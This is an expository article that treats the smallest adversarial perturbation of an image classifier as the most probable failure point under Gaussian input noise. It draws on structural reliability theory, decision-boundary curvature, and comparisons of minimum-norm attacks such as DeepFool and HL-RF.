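# Adversarial examples as most probable failure points, and the curvature of decision boundaries

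## Classifiers, Gaussian input noise and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "panda" or "seven". An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier mislabels, though it differs from a correctly labelled one by a change too small for most people to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to report such examples in deep networks, and they made one for every picture they tried.

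Random noise did surprisingly little harm to the same networks. One of them read handwritten digits from MNIST, whose greyscale images have 784 pixels each, with intensities between 0 and 1. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, computed separately for each image, made the network misread every image. Gaussian noise (an independent bell-curve error on every pixel) with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. At a standard deviation of 1, accuracy was still 51%, although a person can hardly read the digits. The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, which for these images is the per-pixel figure multiplied by 28, the square root of 784. The computed changes therefore had a length of about 1.8, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 had a length of about 8.4 and rarely caused errors.

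Adversarial inputs lie very close to an image, yet they are hard to hit at random. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they are extremely improbable but sit close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers sit among the reals. Other early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neither explanation is necessary, because a linear function of many inputs already has the problem. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by εmn. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and for weights of similar size the score typically changes by only about εm√n. With 784 pixels, the chosen change has about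 28 times the effect of a typical random one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. Their analysis relies on the distance from an image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the label changes, and on how sharply that boundary curves. Researchers are still trying to explain why the distance to the boundary is so small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) discusses more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

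### Scores, margin and failure set

A picture made of d numbers is a point x in d-dimensional space. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, d is 3,072. A classifier with L classes computes L scores, f_1(x) to f_L(x), and returns the label with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so the label does not change.

Fix one input x that the classifier labels correctly, and let c be its correct label. At any nearby point x′ the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its best rival:

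g(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_k(x′), where the maximum runs over all classes k other than c.

A point with a positive margin gets the right label. The failure set consists of the nearby points where the margin is zero or negative. This counts ties as failures, as Fawzi and colleagues also do.

This definition assumes that the correct label stays the same when the picture changes a little. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, where they call the failure set the "error set". The assumption is common in work on noisy images. It is safe for faint noise, but much less safe for the MNIST digits at a standard deviation of 1, where an unreadable seven may no longer have a correct label.

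The decision boundary is the surface where the margin is exactly zero, so that the correct class and a rival score equally. It consists of pieces, one for each rival that comes into play. If the scores are linear, with f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k for some weight vector w_k and constant b_k, then the piece belonging to rival k is flat, and its distance from x is

(f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖.

The division is needed because the margin alone does not measure distance. Multiplying all scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any label or moving the boundary. No such formula gives the distance for a nonlinear network, so finding it requires a search.

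The boundary has a crease where two of its pieces meet. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the curvature at such a crease can be infinite even when every score is linear, so they measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes at a time.

The minimum-norm adversarial perturbation, r*, is the shortest vector r for which x + r lies in the failure set. Its Euclidean length ‖r*‖ is the distance from the input to failure, and x + r* is the corresponding adversarial example. Other definitions are also in use. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image with a particular wrong label, keeping all pixels within their legal range. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the largest change to any single pixel. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews these and several others, including some that fix a radius in advance and look for the most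 damaging point inside it. Euclidean length is the natural choice when comparing adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, because the probability density of that noise depends only on Euclidean length.

### Gaussian noise in many dimensions

Isotropic Gaussian noise turns x into x + σZ, where Z is a vector of d independent standard normal variables and σ is the standard deviation per coordinate. The density of a displacement r is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/(2σ²)), so it is highest at zero and falls off equally in every direction, which is what "isotropic" means. The noise failure rate P_f is the probability that x + σZ lands in the failure set.

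Statements about P_f use the standard normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, Φ(−2) about 0.023 and Φ(−3) about 0.0013. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

Each squared coordinate of Z has mean 1 and variance 2, and the coordinates are independent, so the squared length ‖Z‖² has mean d and variance 2d. The squared length is therefore typically within about √(2d) of d, and taking the square root reduces that spread to about 0.7, however large d becomes. *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) gives an elementary proof that the mean length differs from √d by at most 1/√d and that the variance of the length never exceeds 2. In a simulation with a hundred draws in a million dimensions,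 the average length was 1000.03 and the variance was 0.44. Noise of standard deviation σ therefore almost always has length close to σ√d.

The density of the Gaussian is highest at the centre, but in high dimension almost no draws fall near it because so little of the volume is there. A thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to r^(d−1), which grows faster than the density falls until r is about σ√d. Most draws therefore land near that radius.

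If we fix a unit vector u before drawing the noise, the component of Z along u is the sum of the products u_i Z_i. This sum is normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of the u_i², which is 1. So the noise moves the input by an amount of order σ along any fixed direction, regardless of the dimension.

Ford and colleagues quantify the gap between these two scales. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, a noise vector has a length of about 5.54 but moves the image by only about 0.1 along any direction fixed in advance. If the decision boundary is a plane at distance 0.23, noise crosses it when one normally distributed component exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, which happens in 1% of draws. The other 99% don't cross the boundary, even though they are more than twenty times as long as the distance to it. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of only 0.17, and a 1% failure rate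 would not seem remarkable.

The same fact explains a result that Goodfellow and colleagues got when they trained networks on noisy MNIST images. A network trained in the ordinary way misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images they generated. Training with random shifts of fixed size on every pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. They note that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any given vector, so most noisy training images hardly test the direction in which the network is weak.

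A flat boundary does not explain the MNIST averages as well. With σ = 0.3, a boundary 1.8 away is six standard deviations off, so noise would cross it less than once in a billion draws, but the observed error rate was 4.3%. Curved boundaries might explain some of this gap, but not all of it, because Szegedy and colleagues also tested a linear classifier. Its average adversarial distance was about 1.7, yet its error rate rose from 5.0% to 15.6% as σ went from 0.1 to 0.3. The averaging is the more likely explanation, since some images lie much closer to the boundary than others, and those few can account for nearly all the failures. The search for the smallest perturbation was also approximate, so some true distances may have been shorter than the recorded ones. The theory relates distance to failure rate for individual inputs, and an average distance is a poor guide to an average failure rate.

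### Curvature and its sign

At a point on a curve in a plane, the curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. A straight line has curvature zero, and a circle of radius 10 has curvature 0.1 everywhere.

A decision boundary in d dimensions can bend differently in different directions. At a point p on a smooth piece of the boundary, take the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and any direction tangent to it. The plane containing both cuts the boundary along a curve, and the curvature of that curve is the boundary's curvature in the chosen tangent direction. Among all the tangent directions there are d − 1, at right angles to one another, that describe the bending completely. Step a distance t_i along each of them, and the boundary departs from its tangent plane by approximately

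h = ½(κ_1 t_1² + κ_2 t_2² + … + κ_{d−1} t_{d−1}²).

The κ_i are the principal curvatures. The curvature in any tangent direction is a weighted average of the κ_i, so the largest and smallest κ_i are the maximum and minimum curvatures over all tangent directions.

Their sign depends on which direction of h is positive, which here is the side away from the input. If κ_i is positive, the boundary bends away from the input in direction i, which makes the failure region smaller and failure in noise rarer. If κ_i is negative, the boundary bends toward the input and failure is more common. If the failure set is a ball of radius R and the input lies outside it, every principal curvature is +1/R. If the input lies inside a ball of radius R and everything outside the ball is failure, every principal curvature is −1/R. Real boundaries can have curvatures of both signs at once, like a saddle.

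Tiny curvatures can matter because there are so many of them. In the earlier example, d = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and the boundary is 0.23 away at its nearest point. Suppose every κ_i is 0.01, which corresponds to a radius of 100. The boundary would look straight in any single slice, since a sideways step of 0.1 changes its height by only 0.00005. But noise moves the input in all 3,071 tangent directions at once, so h averages about 0.15, which puts the boundary farther away by two thirds of its original distance where the noise lands.

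Sign conventions for curvature differ, so readers who compare papers need to check which one each paper uses. Reversing the direction of the normal reverses the sign of every κ_i, and some authors use no sign at all. Fawzi and colleagues consider balls on both sides of the boundary. At each boundary point they take the radius of the largest ball that fits on the tighter side, and they define κ as one divided by the smallest such radius over the entire boundary. This κ is a worst-case value for the whole boundary. It is never negative, and it does not indicate whether the bending helps or hurts a particular input.

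### The same question in structural engineering

Structural engineers had been working on a problem of this form since the mid-1970s. The loads, material properties and operating conditions of a building or bridge vary at random, and the engineer wants the probability that they combine to make it fail. Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024), in *UQ[py]Lab user manual Structural reliability (Rare event estimation)*, set the problem up with a limit-state function that is positive while the structure is safe and zero or negative once it fails. The limit state is the surface where this function equals zero, and the failure probability is the total probability of the region beyond it. If the noisy pixels replace the random loads and the margin g replaces the limit-state function, this probability is the noise failure rate of a classifier. Engineers usually have to transform their variables into independent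 standard normal ones first, whereas an image in Gaussian noise only needs x subtracted and the result divided by σ. The probabilities of interest are often tiny, down to about one in a hundred million, and plain simulation takes some 100,000 runs of the structural model to estimate even a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10%. Engineers therefore developed approximations that start from the most probable failing state, called the design point, and correct for the principal curvatures of the limit state around it. The manual's formulas use the sign convention described above for these curvatures but measure length in units of noise, so a curvature of κ_i in pixel units appears there as σκ_i.

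## The smallest adversarial perturbation as the most probable failure point

For an image classifier with Gaussian noise added to its input, the engineers' design point is the nearest misclassified image, which is the minimum-norm adversarial example. The proof is a few lines long and uses only the shape of the Gaussian density.

If we add noise σZ to an input x that the classifier labels correctly, the density of a displacement r is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/(2σ²)). Among the displacements that cause failure, meaning those for which x + r lies in the failure set, the shortest, r*, has the highest density, so the design point is x + r*. This holds for any network architecture and any shape of failure set, as long as a shortest failing displacement exists. One exists if the scores are continuous and the failure set is not empty, because ties count as failures and so the failure set contains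 its boundary.

The noise level σ affects how steeply the density falls, but not which of two points has the higher density, so the design point does not move when σ changes. Its distance in units of noise, β = ‖r*‖/σ, does change. This distance is called the reliability index. Marelli and colleagues call it the Hasofer–Lind index, after the two engineers who introduced it in 1974. Broccardo and Royset explain in *Beyond the Design Point* that earlier indices changed when an engineer wrote the same failure criterion in a different mathematical form, whereas β depends only on the surface where failure begins. Rescaling a classifier's scores therefore does not change β.

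The vector r* ends on the decision boundary, because any point deeper inside the failure set could be moved slightly toward x and still fail. Where the boundary is smooth, r* also meets it at a right angle. Otherwise, moving its endpoint slightly along the boundary would give a shorter displacement that still fails.

In engineering, the design point is often informative in itself. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) computes it for a slope whose soil strength varies randomly from place to place, so the design point is a map of soil strength across the slope. Cohesion in that map averages 86% of its mean value and drops to 72% in a weak zone below the slope face, while the friction angle stays close to 20 degrees. The map shows engineers where the slope is weakest, much as r* shows which combination of pixel changes a classifier is least robust to.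 Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML*, a package for estimating how often neural networks fail in noise, uses this correspondence directly and can run standard adversarial attacks to search for the most probable failure point.

### The flat estimate

The failure rate depends on the whole failure set, so the peak of the density is not enough to determine it. The simplest estimate replaces the decision boundary with its tangent plane at the design point and treats everything beyond the plane as failure.

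Let u be the unit vector in the direction of r*. On this approximation a displacement fails when its component along u is at least ‖r*‖. For the noise σZ the condition is σ(u·Z) ≥ ‖r*‖, or u·Z ≥ β after dividing by σ. Since u·Z is a standard normal variable whatever the dimension, the probability is

1 − Φ(β) = Φ(−β).

This is the flat estimate, which engineers call the first-order reliability method, or FORM. The d − 1 components of the noise perpendicular to u do not affect the estimate, because moving parallel to a plane never crosses it. If the boundary is a plane, the estimate is exact in any number of dimensions.

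For a plane, the distance can also be calculated from the failure rate: a rate of P_f at noise level σ implies ‖r*‖ = −σΦ⁻¹(P_f). This gives the figure of 0.23 in the example of Ford and colleagues, where d = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and the failure rate is 1%. Changing the noise level for the same plane changes the failure rate but not the nearest adversarial example. Halving the noise to 0.05 raises β from 2.33 to 4.65, so fewer than two draws in a million fail. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers β to 1.16, and about 12% of draws fail.

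Ford and colleagues picture the example as a plane slicing the sphere of radius 5.54 near which the noise lands. A 1% failure rate means that the plane cuts off about 1% of the sphere's surface. In three dimensions, such a plane lies 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it lies only 4% of the way, because most of the surface is close to any given equator.

### Most probable point and typical failure

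The design point is the "most probable failure point" only in the sense that it has the highest probability density in the failure set. Noise almost never lands near it because the region around it has too little volume. Noise almost never lands near the clean image for the same reason.

This is easy to check for the plane in the example, where a failing draw must have a component of at least 2.33 noise units along r* and rarely has much more. Broccardo and Royset give the mean of this component as φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. The mean here is 2.67 noise units, or 0.267 in pixel units, and the plane is at 0.233. Half of all failures lie within 0.025 of the plane. The other 3,071 components of a failing draw are ordinary noise, with a combined length of about 5.54 in pixel units. A typical failure therefore makes an angle of about 87 degrees with r*, close to the 90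 degrees of a typical harmless draw.

The density at such a failure is lower than at the design point by a factor of more than 10^660, but there is so much more volume far from the design point that noise failures still occur there. Even a ball of radius 5 around the design point, more than twenty times as wide as the distance from the image to the plane, contains fewer than one noise draw in ten trillion.

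Averaging many failures recovers the adversarial direction, at least for a plane, because the sideways components cancel and leave a vector of length 0.267 along r*. The cancellation is slow. It takes about 430 failures, or about 43,000 draws at a 1% failure rate, before the leftover sideways noise is as short as the component along r*.

Reliability engineers disagree about how much of the failure probability comes from the neighbourhood of the design point. Marelli and colleagues justify the flat estimate by saying that most of the failure probability comes from the region closest to the origin, which corresponds to the clean image. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) makes a similar claim about the neighbourhood of the design point, but mainly for problems with few variables. Chiron (2023), in a thesis on high-dimensional reliability, follows Katafygiotis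 and Zuev in arguing that design points typically lie much closer to the origin than the thin shell where nearly all the noise lands, and that their neighbourhoods have negligible probability. Zhang, Xu and Zio also consider the design point less relevant in high dimensions.

Much of the disagreement goes away once distance along r* is separated from distance perpendicular to it. Along r*, most failures lie just beyond the boundary, as the usual justification assumes. In the perpendicular directions they lie far from the design point, as the critics point out. But that distance does not invalidate the flat estimate on its own, because it is just as large when the boundary is a plane and the estimate is exact. The estimate requires the boundary to still be close to the tangent plane about 5.5 units to the side, where the noise lands. This condition is demanding, because if the boundary has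 receded there by only 0.04, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

### Two extreme failure sets

The flat estimate can be far too high when the failure set comes close to the input but occupies little of the space. Suppose the classifier in the running example fails only at points that lie beyond the plane and within a sideways distance of 5 from the line through x and x + r*. The failure set is now a tube with a flat end facing the input. The design point, β and the flat estimate of 1% are unchanged. But the noise has a sideways length of about 5.54, and hardly ever less than 5.3, so it nearly always misses the tube, and the true failure rate is below one in 10^15.

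A tube of radius 5 is very thin in 3,072 dimensions, even though its radius is much larger than the 0.23 distance from its end to the image. The boundary at the design point is a flat disc, so nothing measured there would reveal how thin the tube is. Szegedy and colleagues guessed early on that adversarial inputs lie close to every image yet are extremely improbable, which amounts to saying that failure sets consist of thin regions like this one. An adversary can easily exploit such a set, but the classifier would look nearly perfect in random testing.

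The opposite extreme is a classifier that fails everywhere outside a ball of radius R with its centre at the input. Every point on the surface of the ball is equally near, so there is no unique design point and no preferred adversarial direction. The noise fails whenever its length exceeds R. Its squared length in noise units, ‖Z‖², follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Hence

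P_f = P(χ²_d ≥ β²), with β = R/σ.

In two dimensions this probability equals exp(−β²/2). At β = 2.33 it is 6.7%, so the flat estimate of 1% is too low by a factor of nearly seven. In 3,072 dimensions the same β corresponds to a radius of 0.23, which practically every noise vector exceeds, so failure is almost certain. For a failure rate of 1%, the ball would need a radius of about 5.71, for which β is 57 and the flat estimate is below 10^−700.

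Spheres are common test cases in reliability engineering. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), for example, uses failure surfaces composed of planes and spheres in Gaussian spaces of any dimension. A ball-shaped safe region also gives the highest possible failure rate for a given distance. By the definition of r*, no point closer than ‖r*‖ fails, so the failure rate cannot exceed P(χ²_d ≥ β²). With thousands of pixels, this bound is close to 1 unless β is close to √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The same distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate, from practically zero to practically one.

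The generalised reliability index, −Φ⁻¹(P_f), puts the two errors on one scale. It equals β for a plane. It is about 8 for the tube, where β is 2.33, and 2.33 for the larger ball, where β is 57.

Neither extreme is possible if the scores are linear. With ten classes, the failure set is a union of at most nine half-spaces, one for each competing class, and none of them is closer than ‖r*‖. The failure rate is therefore between Φ(−β) and nine times that, which is 1% to 9% in the running example. A failure rate far outside this range is possible only if the boundary bends or breaks off.

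### Small noise and the instanton

Probabilists reach the same point from another direction. Large-deviation theory studies how fast the probability of a rare event vanishes as the noise gets weaker. For Gaussian noise and a fixed failure set of ordinary shape, the central result is

−σ² ln P_f → ½‖r*‖² as σ → 0.

So the distance to the nearest failure determines the exponential rate at which failures disappear. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*, call the minimising point the "instanton", a name inspired by theoretical physics. This point minimises a function called the rate function. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) shows that for Gaussian variables the rate function is the negative logarithm of the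 density, so minimising it maximises the density. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) calls the same point the "dominating point".

*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit by simulating two quantities that random forcing pushes away from rest, and estimating the probability that a certain combination of them exceeds a threshold at the end. With 2,000 time steps, the problem has 4,000 independent Gaussian inputs. As the variance of the forcing falls from 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the probability falls from 0.19 to 0.0012, 3.7 × 10^−22 and 5.0 × 10^−203. Multiplying the negative logarithm of each probability by the variance gives 16.6, 6.7, 4.9 and 4.7, which approaches a constant as the theory predicts. This problem has more inputs than a CIFAR-10 image has numbers, so a large dimension does not by itself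 make the nearest failure irrelevant. The nearest failure probably still matters here because the boundary bends appreciably in only a few of the 4,000 directions.

Li and colleagues also work out how failures spread around the instanton when the noise is small. The failures extend a distance of order σ² beyond it along the normal and spread by order σ in each sideways direction. For a distant plane, the distance along the normal is roughly σ²/‖r*‖. This is 0.043 in the running example, close to the exact mean overshoot of 0.034.

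These results hold for a fixed dimension as σ approaches zero, and the tube shows what can happen at larger σ. At σ = 0.1, the noise is too long to fit inside the tube, and the failure rate is less than one in 10^15. Reducing σ by a fifth, to 0.08, raises the failure rate to Φ(−2.91), or 0.18%, because the noise's sideways length is then about 4.43 and it nearly always fits. Below σ = 0.08, failure becomes rarer as the noise weakens, and the flat estimate is almost exact.

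Versions of the theory that give the probability itself, not only its exponential rate, need more assumptions. Li and colleagues require a smooth boundary with a single nearest point. At that point, the boundary must curve toward the input less tightly than a sphere of radius ‖r*‖ centered on the input. The ball violates this condition in every direction. Li and colleagues also remark that uniqueness is hard to verify in high dimensions. Schorlepp and colleagues note that the method extends to several separate nearest points and to continuous families of them, such as the surface of a ball.

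### What the identity requires

For the design point to be the smallest adversarial perturbation, the noise density must depend only on Euclidean length and decrease with it. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. Chiron treats a broader family of spherically symmetric distributions, including a heavy-tailed one, for which the nearest failure is still the most probable. The flat estimate then uses the distribution function of a single coordinate of that noise in place of Φ.

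When noise is correlated, the smallest perturbation in Euclidean distance is not necessarily the most probable failure point. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, its density at a perturbation r depends on the Mahalanobis distance, √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), which measures each direction in units of the noise's own spread. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) makes this point for electricity grids, where the most probable collapse generally differs from the nearest one in Euclidean distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and, independently, 0.3 in another at right angles to it. One flat piece of the boundary lies 0.2 away in the first direction and another 0.45 away in the second. The smallest Euclidean perturbation reaches the first piece, which is two standard deviations away and which noise crosses 2.3% of the time. The second piece is only 1.5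 standard deviations away, and noise crosses it 6.7% of the time. Similarly, when image noise varies smoothly across neighbouring pixels, a fine-grained perturbation has a larger Mahalanobis distance than a smooth one of equal Euclidean length.

The attack must also minimise Euclidean length. As *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) makes explicit, which adversarial perturbation is smallest depends on the measure of distance, and many attacks minimise the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) gives the minimum size for a locally linear classifier under each measure. Even when the boundary is a plane, the measures lead to different points, because the Euclidean minimum changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, while the maximum-norm minimum changes every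 pixel by the same amount. If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution, the maximum-norm point in the running example is 0.29 from the image instead of 0.23, and the noise density there is about a fifth of its value at the design point. For a general classifier, a smallest maximum-norm perturbation of size ε shows only that ‖r*‖ lies between ε and ε√d. With 3,072 numbers per image, these bounds differ by a factor of 55, so a maximum-norm result is nearly useless for computing β.

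There may also be several design points. Breitung insists in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that an asymptotic estimate of the failure probability must include all the globally nearest points. Bourinet lists multiple most probable points among the sources of uncontrolled bias in the flat estimate in *Strengths and limits of reliability assessment methods*. The identity holds for each of these points, since each is a smallest adversarial perturbation, but Φ(−β) counts only one.

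Gaussian noise regularly pushes pixels in real images below black or above white, and software usually clips them back into range. The most probable failing noise vector is still the shortest adversarial perturbation, but only among those that keep every pixel within its limits. This is because clipping never moves a pixel farther from its original value, so if a noisy image fails after clipping, the clipped image is itself a valid failure at least as near to x. Szegedy and colleagues searched for this same perturbation, except that they chose a particular wrong label. With clipping, however, the flat estimate Φ(−β) is no longer exact, even for a linear classifier. Most of an MNIST digit is black background, where clipping cancels every downward step of the noise, so a flat boundary in the space of images corresponds to a bent one in the space of noise vectors.

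## Finding the nearest failure and the cost of missing it

Finding the design point of a neural network means minimising ½‖r‖² subject to g(x + r) ≤ 0, where g is the margin. Machine-learning researchers call a method for solving this problem a minimum-norm attack, and engineers call it a design-point search.

Where the boundary is smooth, r* meets it at a right angle. Marelli and colleagues write this as two conditions, from which they derive the standard engineering search:

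g(x + r) = 0 and r = −λ∇g(x + r).

Here ∇g is the gradient, the vector of the margin's rates of change with each pixel, and λ is a positive number called the Lagrange multiplier. A search that reaches the boundary has found an adversarial example, but not necessarily the nearest one. Even a point that meets both conditions may be nearest only among its neighbours, with a closer failure in another direction.

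### DeepFool and the engineering search

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed one of the earliest fast attacks of this kind. The engineering method is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler search, or HL-RF, which dates from 1978. If r is the current displacement, and g and ∇g are the margin and its gradient at x + r, the two methods update r as follows:

DeepFool: r_new = r − (g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

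HL-RF: r_new = ((∇g·r − g) / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

DeepFool and HL-RF both replace the margin with its linear approximation at the current point, which turns the boundary into a plane. DeepFool then moves to the point on that plane nearest to the current point, while HL-RF moves to the one nearest to the original input. They take the same first step, when the displacement r from the original input is zero, and if the margin is linear, both finish there. After that, HL-RF keeps only the part of r that lies along the current gradient, while DeepFool also keeps the part perpendicular to it.

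For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by a and b gives a margin of 1 − a − ab. Both methods first move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the margin is exactly zero, and DeepFool stops there. But the boundary's normal at (1, 0) is 45 degrees away from the displacement, so (1, 0) can't be the nearest point. HL-RF continues to (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.70, 0.42), and settles at (0.72, 0.38). That point is 0.82 from the start, so DeepFool's distance of 1 is 22% too long.

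Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm, DeepFool, greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. They note that for two classes it is a known version of Newton's method for solving g = 0, an equation that doesn't include distance from the input. With more than two classes, DeepFool linearises the margin against each rival class and steps to the nearest of the resulting planes. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

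HL-RF can overshoot, as it does in the example before coming back. Near the design point, a full step multiplies the sideways error in tangent direction i by about −κ_i‖r*‖. The search therefore converges only if every principal curvature is smaller in size than 1/‖r*‖, and a sharply curved boundary can make it oscillate indefinitely. Marelli and colleagues describe an improved version that shortens the step until a weighted sum of the distance and |g| has fallen far enough. Engineers still use the basic search for mild problems. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, the search needs one step on a linear substitute for the slope simulation, and the flat-boundary estimate of 0.109 falls inside the interval from random simulation.

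### How much the missing projection matters

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool against both conditions for a nearest point. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations could typically be shrunk by about a tenth before the images stopped fooling the network, so DeepFool was overshooting the boundary. A search along the line back to the input corrects this. The direction was a bigger problem. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18, an angle of 82 degrees.

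Their remedy is to run DeepFool until it crosses the boundary, project the displacement onto the gradient there, and repeat if the projected point is classified correctly. Where g = 0, this projection is exactly an HL-RF step. The remedy raised the cosine for the ResNet-18 to 0.72, still well short of 1. However, a network built from piecewise linear units has creases in its boundary, and the displacement to a nearest point on a crease need not be perpendicular to either side.

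The distances are easier to interpret. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the median distance fell from 0.26 with DeepFool to 0.09 with the projection, while the number of gradient computations per image rose from 14 to 25. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) had already traced DeepFool's long perturbations to the same cause, and to the fact that it stops at the first misclassified point. Its attack adds a pull towards the original image, a final search and random restarts, each of which improved the results.

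Penalty methods instead replace the constraint with a penalty term in the objective. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises ‖r‖² + c·max(g(x + r), 0) and tries several values of the weight c. If c is too small, x + r is still classified correctly at the minimum, and if c is very large, the penalty outweighs ‖r‖² and the search does little to shorten r. The search can be slow and unreliable. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, it used about 90,000 gradient computations per image to reach a median perturbation size of 0.12 on the larger CIFAR-10 network. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it found adversarial examples for fewer than 5% of images, although two other attacks succeeded on all of them.

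### From an error in distance to an error in probability

A successful attack returns a point in the failure set, so that point's distance from the original image is an upper bound on ‖r*‖. Dividing this distance by σ gives a reliability index of at least β, so the flat estimate is either exactly right or too low. Averaging over many images doesn't remove this error because its sign is always the same.

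The error grows quickly in the probability. At β = 4.75 the flat estimate is about 1.0 in a million. If an attack overstates the distance by 10%, the index becomes 5.225 and the estimate drops to about 0.09 in a million, roughly twelve times too low. For an overstatement by a fraction δ, the factor is approximately

(1 + δ) exp(β²(δ + δ²/2)).

The exponent contains β², so the same percentage error does more damage when failures are rarer.

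| Distance overstated by | Estimate too low by a factor of, at β = 2.33 | Estimate too low by a factor of, at β = 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 170 |

To estimate the failure probability within a factor of two at β = 4.75, an attack has to find the distance to within about 3%. DeepFool's error is much larger on modern networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the median distance to the nearest known failure is 0.09, but the median distance DeepFool reports is 0.26. For an image with these two distances and noise of σ = 0.045, the flat estimate is 2.3% with the shorter distance and about four in a billion with the longer one.

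### How close current attacks come

Nobody knows the true distance to the nearest failure for large networks, so researchers compare each attack with the best result from any attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks in 815 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It recorded the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches all these distances, and 0% if it finds no failure within the largest of them.

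For Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the best of 42 implementations scored 92.9%, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%. Scores depend on the code as well as the algorithm. On ImageNet, one attack scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its original version, which used a different loss function.

These scores are less reassuring than they look, because a high score can accompany a large percentage error in distance. On a given model, the shortfall from 100% is the attack's average excess distance divided by the difference between the largest and the average best-known distance. If the average were a fifth of the largest, a score of 92.9% would mean distances 28% too long on average. At β = 4.75, an error of that size would make a probability estimate badly wrong.

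Combining attacks does much better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) built ensembles that keep the shortest perturbation any member finds for each image. For Euclidean distance, they pooled six attacks, with extra runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels and, for most attacks, random restarts. They used a greedy procedure on 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models to set the number of passes through the network for each run, then tested the result on 13 other models with 1,000 images each.

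The ensemble averaged 98.83% on the 13 new models with 4,000 passes per image, and 99.56% with 12,000. If the average distance is again a fifth of the largest, 99.56% means that distances are about 1.8% too long and that a flat estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 4.75. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark ensemble, scored lower on 12 of the 13 models. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack found no failure within a distance of 3.0 for 20.3% of images, compared with 15.5% for the new ensemble.

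But the ensemble's members come from the same pool that defines the best-known distances, so running the entire pool would score 100% by definition. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is relative to the pool, and that the pool contains only gradient-based attacks. DeepFool's history suggests that this limitation matters. In 2015 its perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network averaged 2.3% of the image's length, against 2.4% for the penalty search of Szegedy and colleagues, so both looked close to optimal. Later attacks cut DeepFool's distances by about two thirds on newer networks. Agreement among attacks is decent evidence that the nearest failure is about as far away as they find, but they may all miss the same closer failure.

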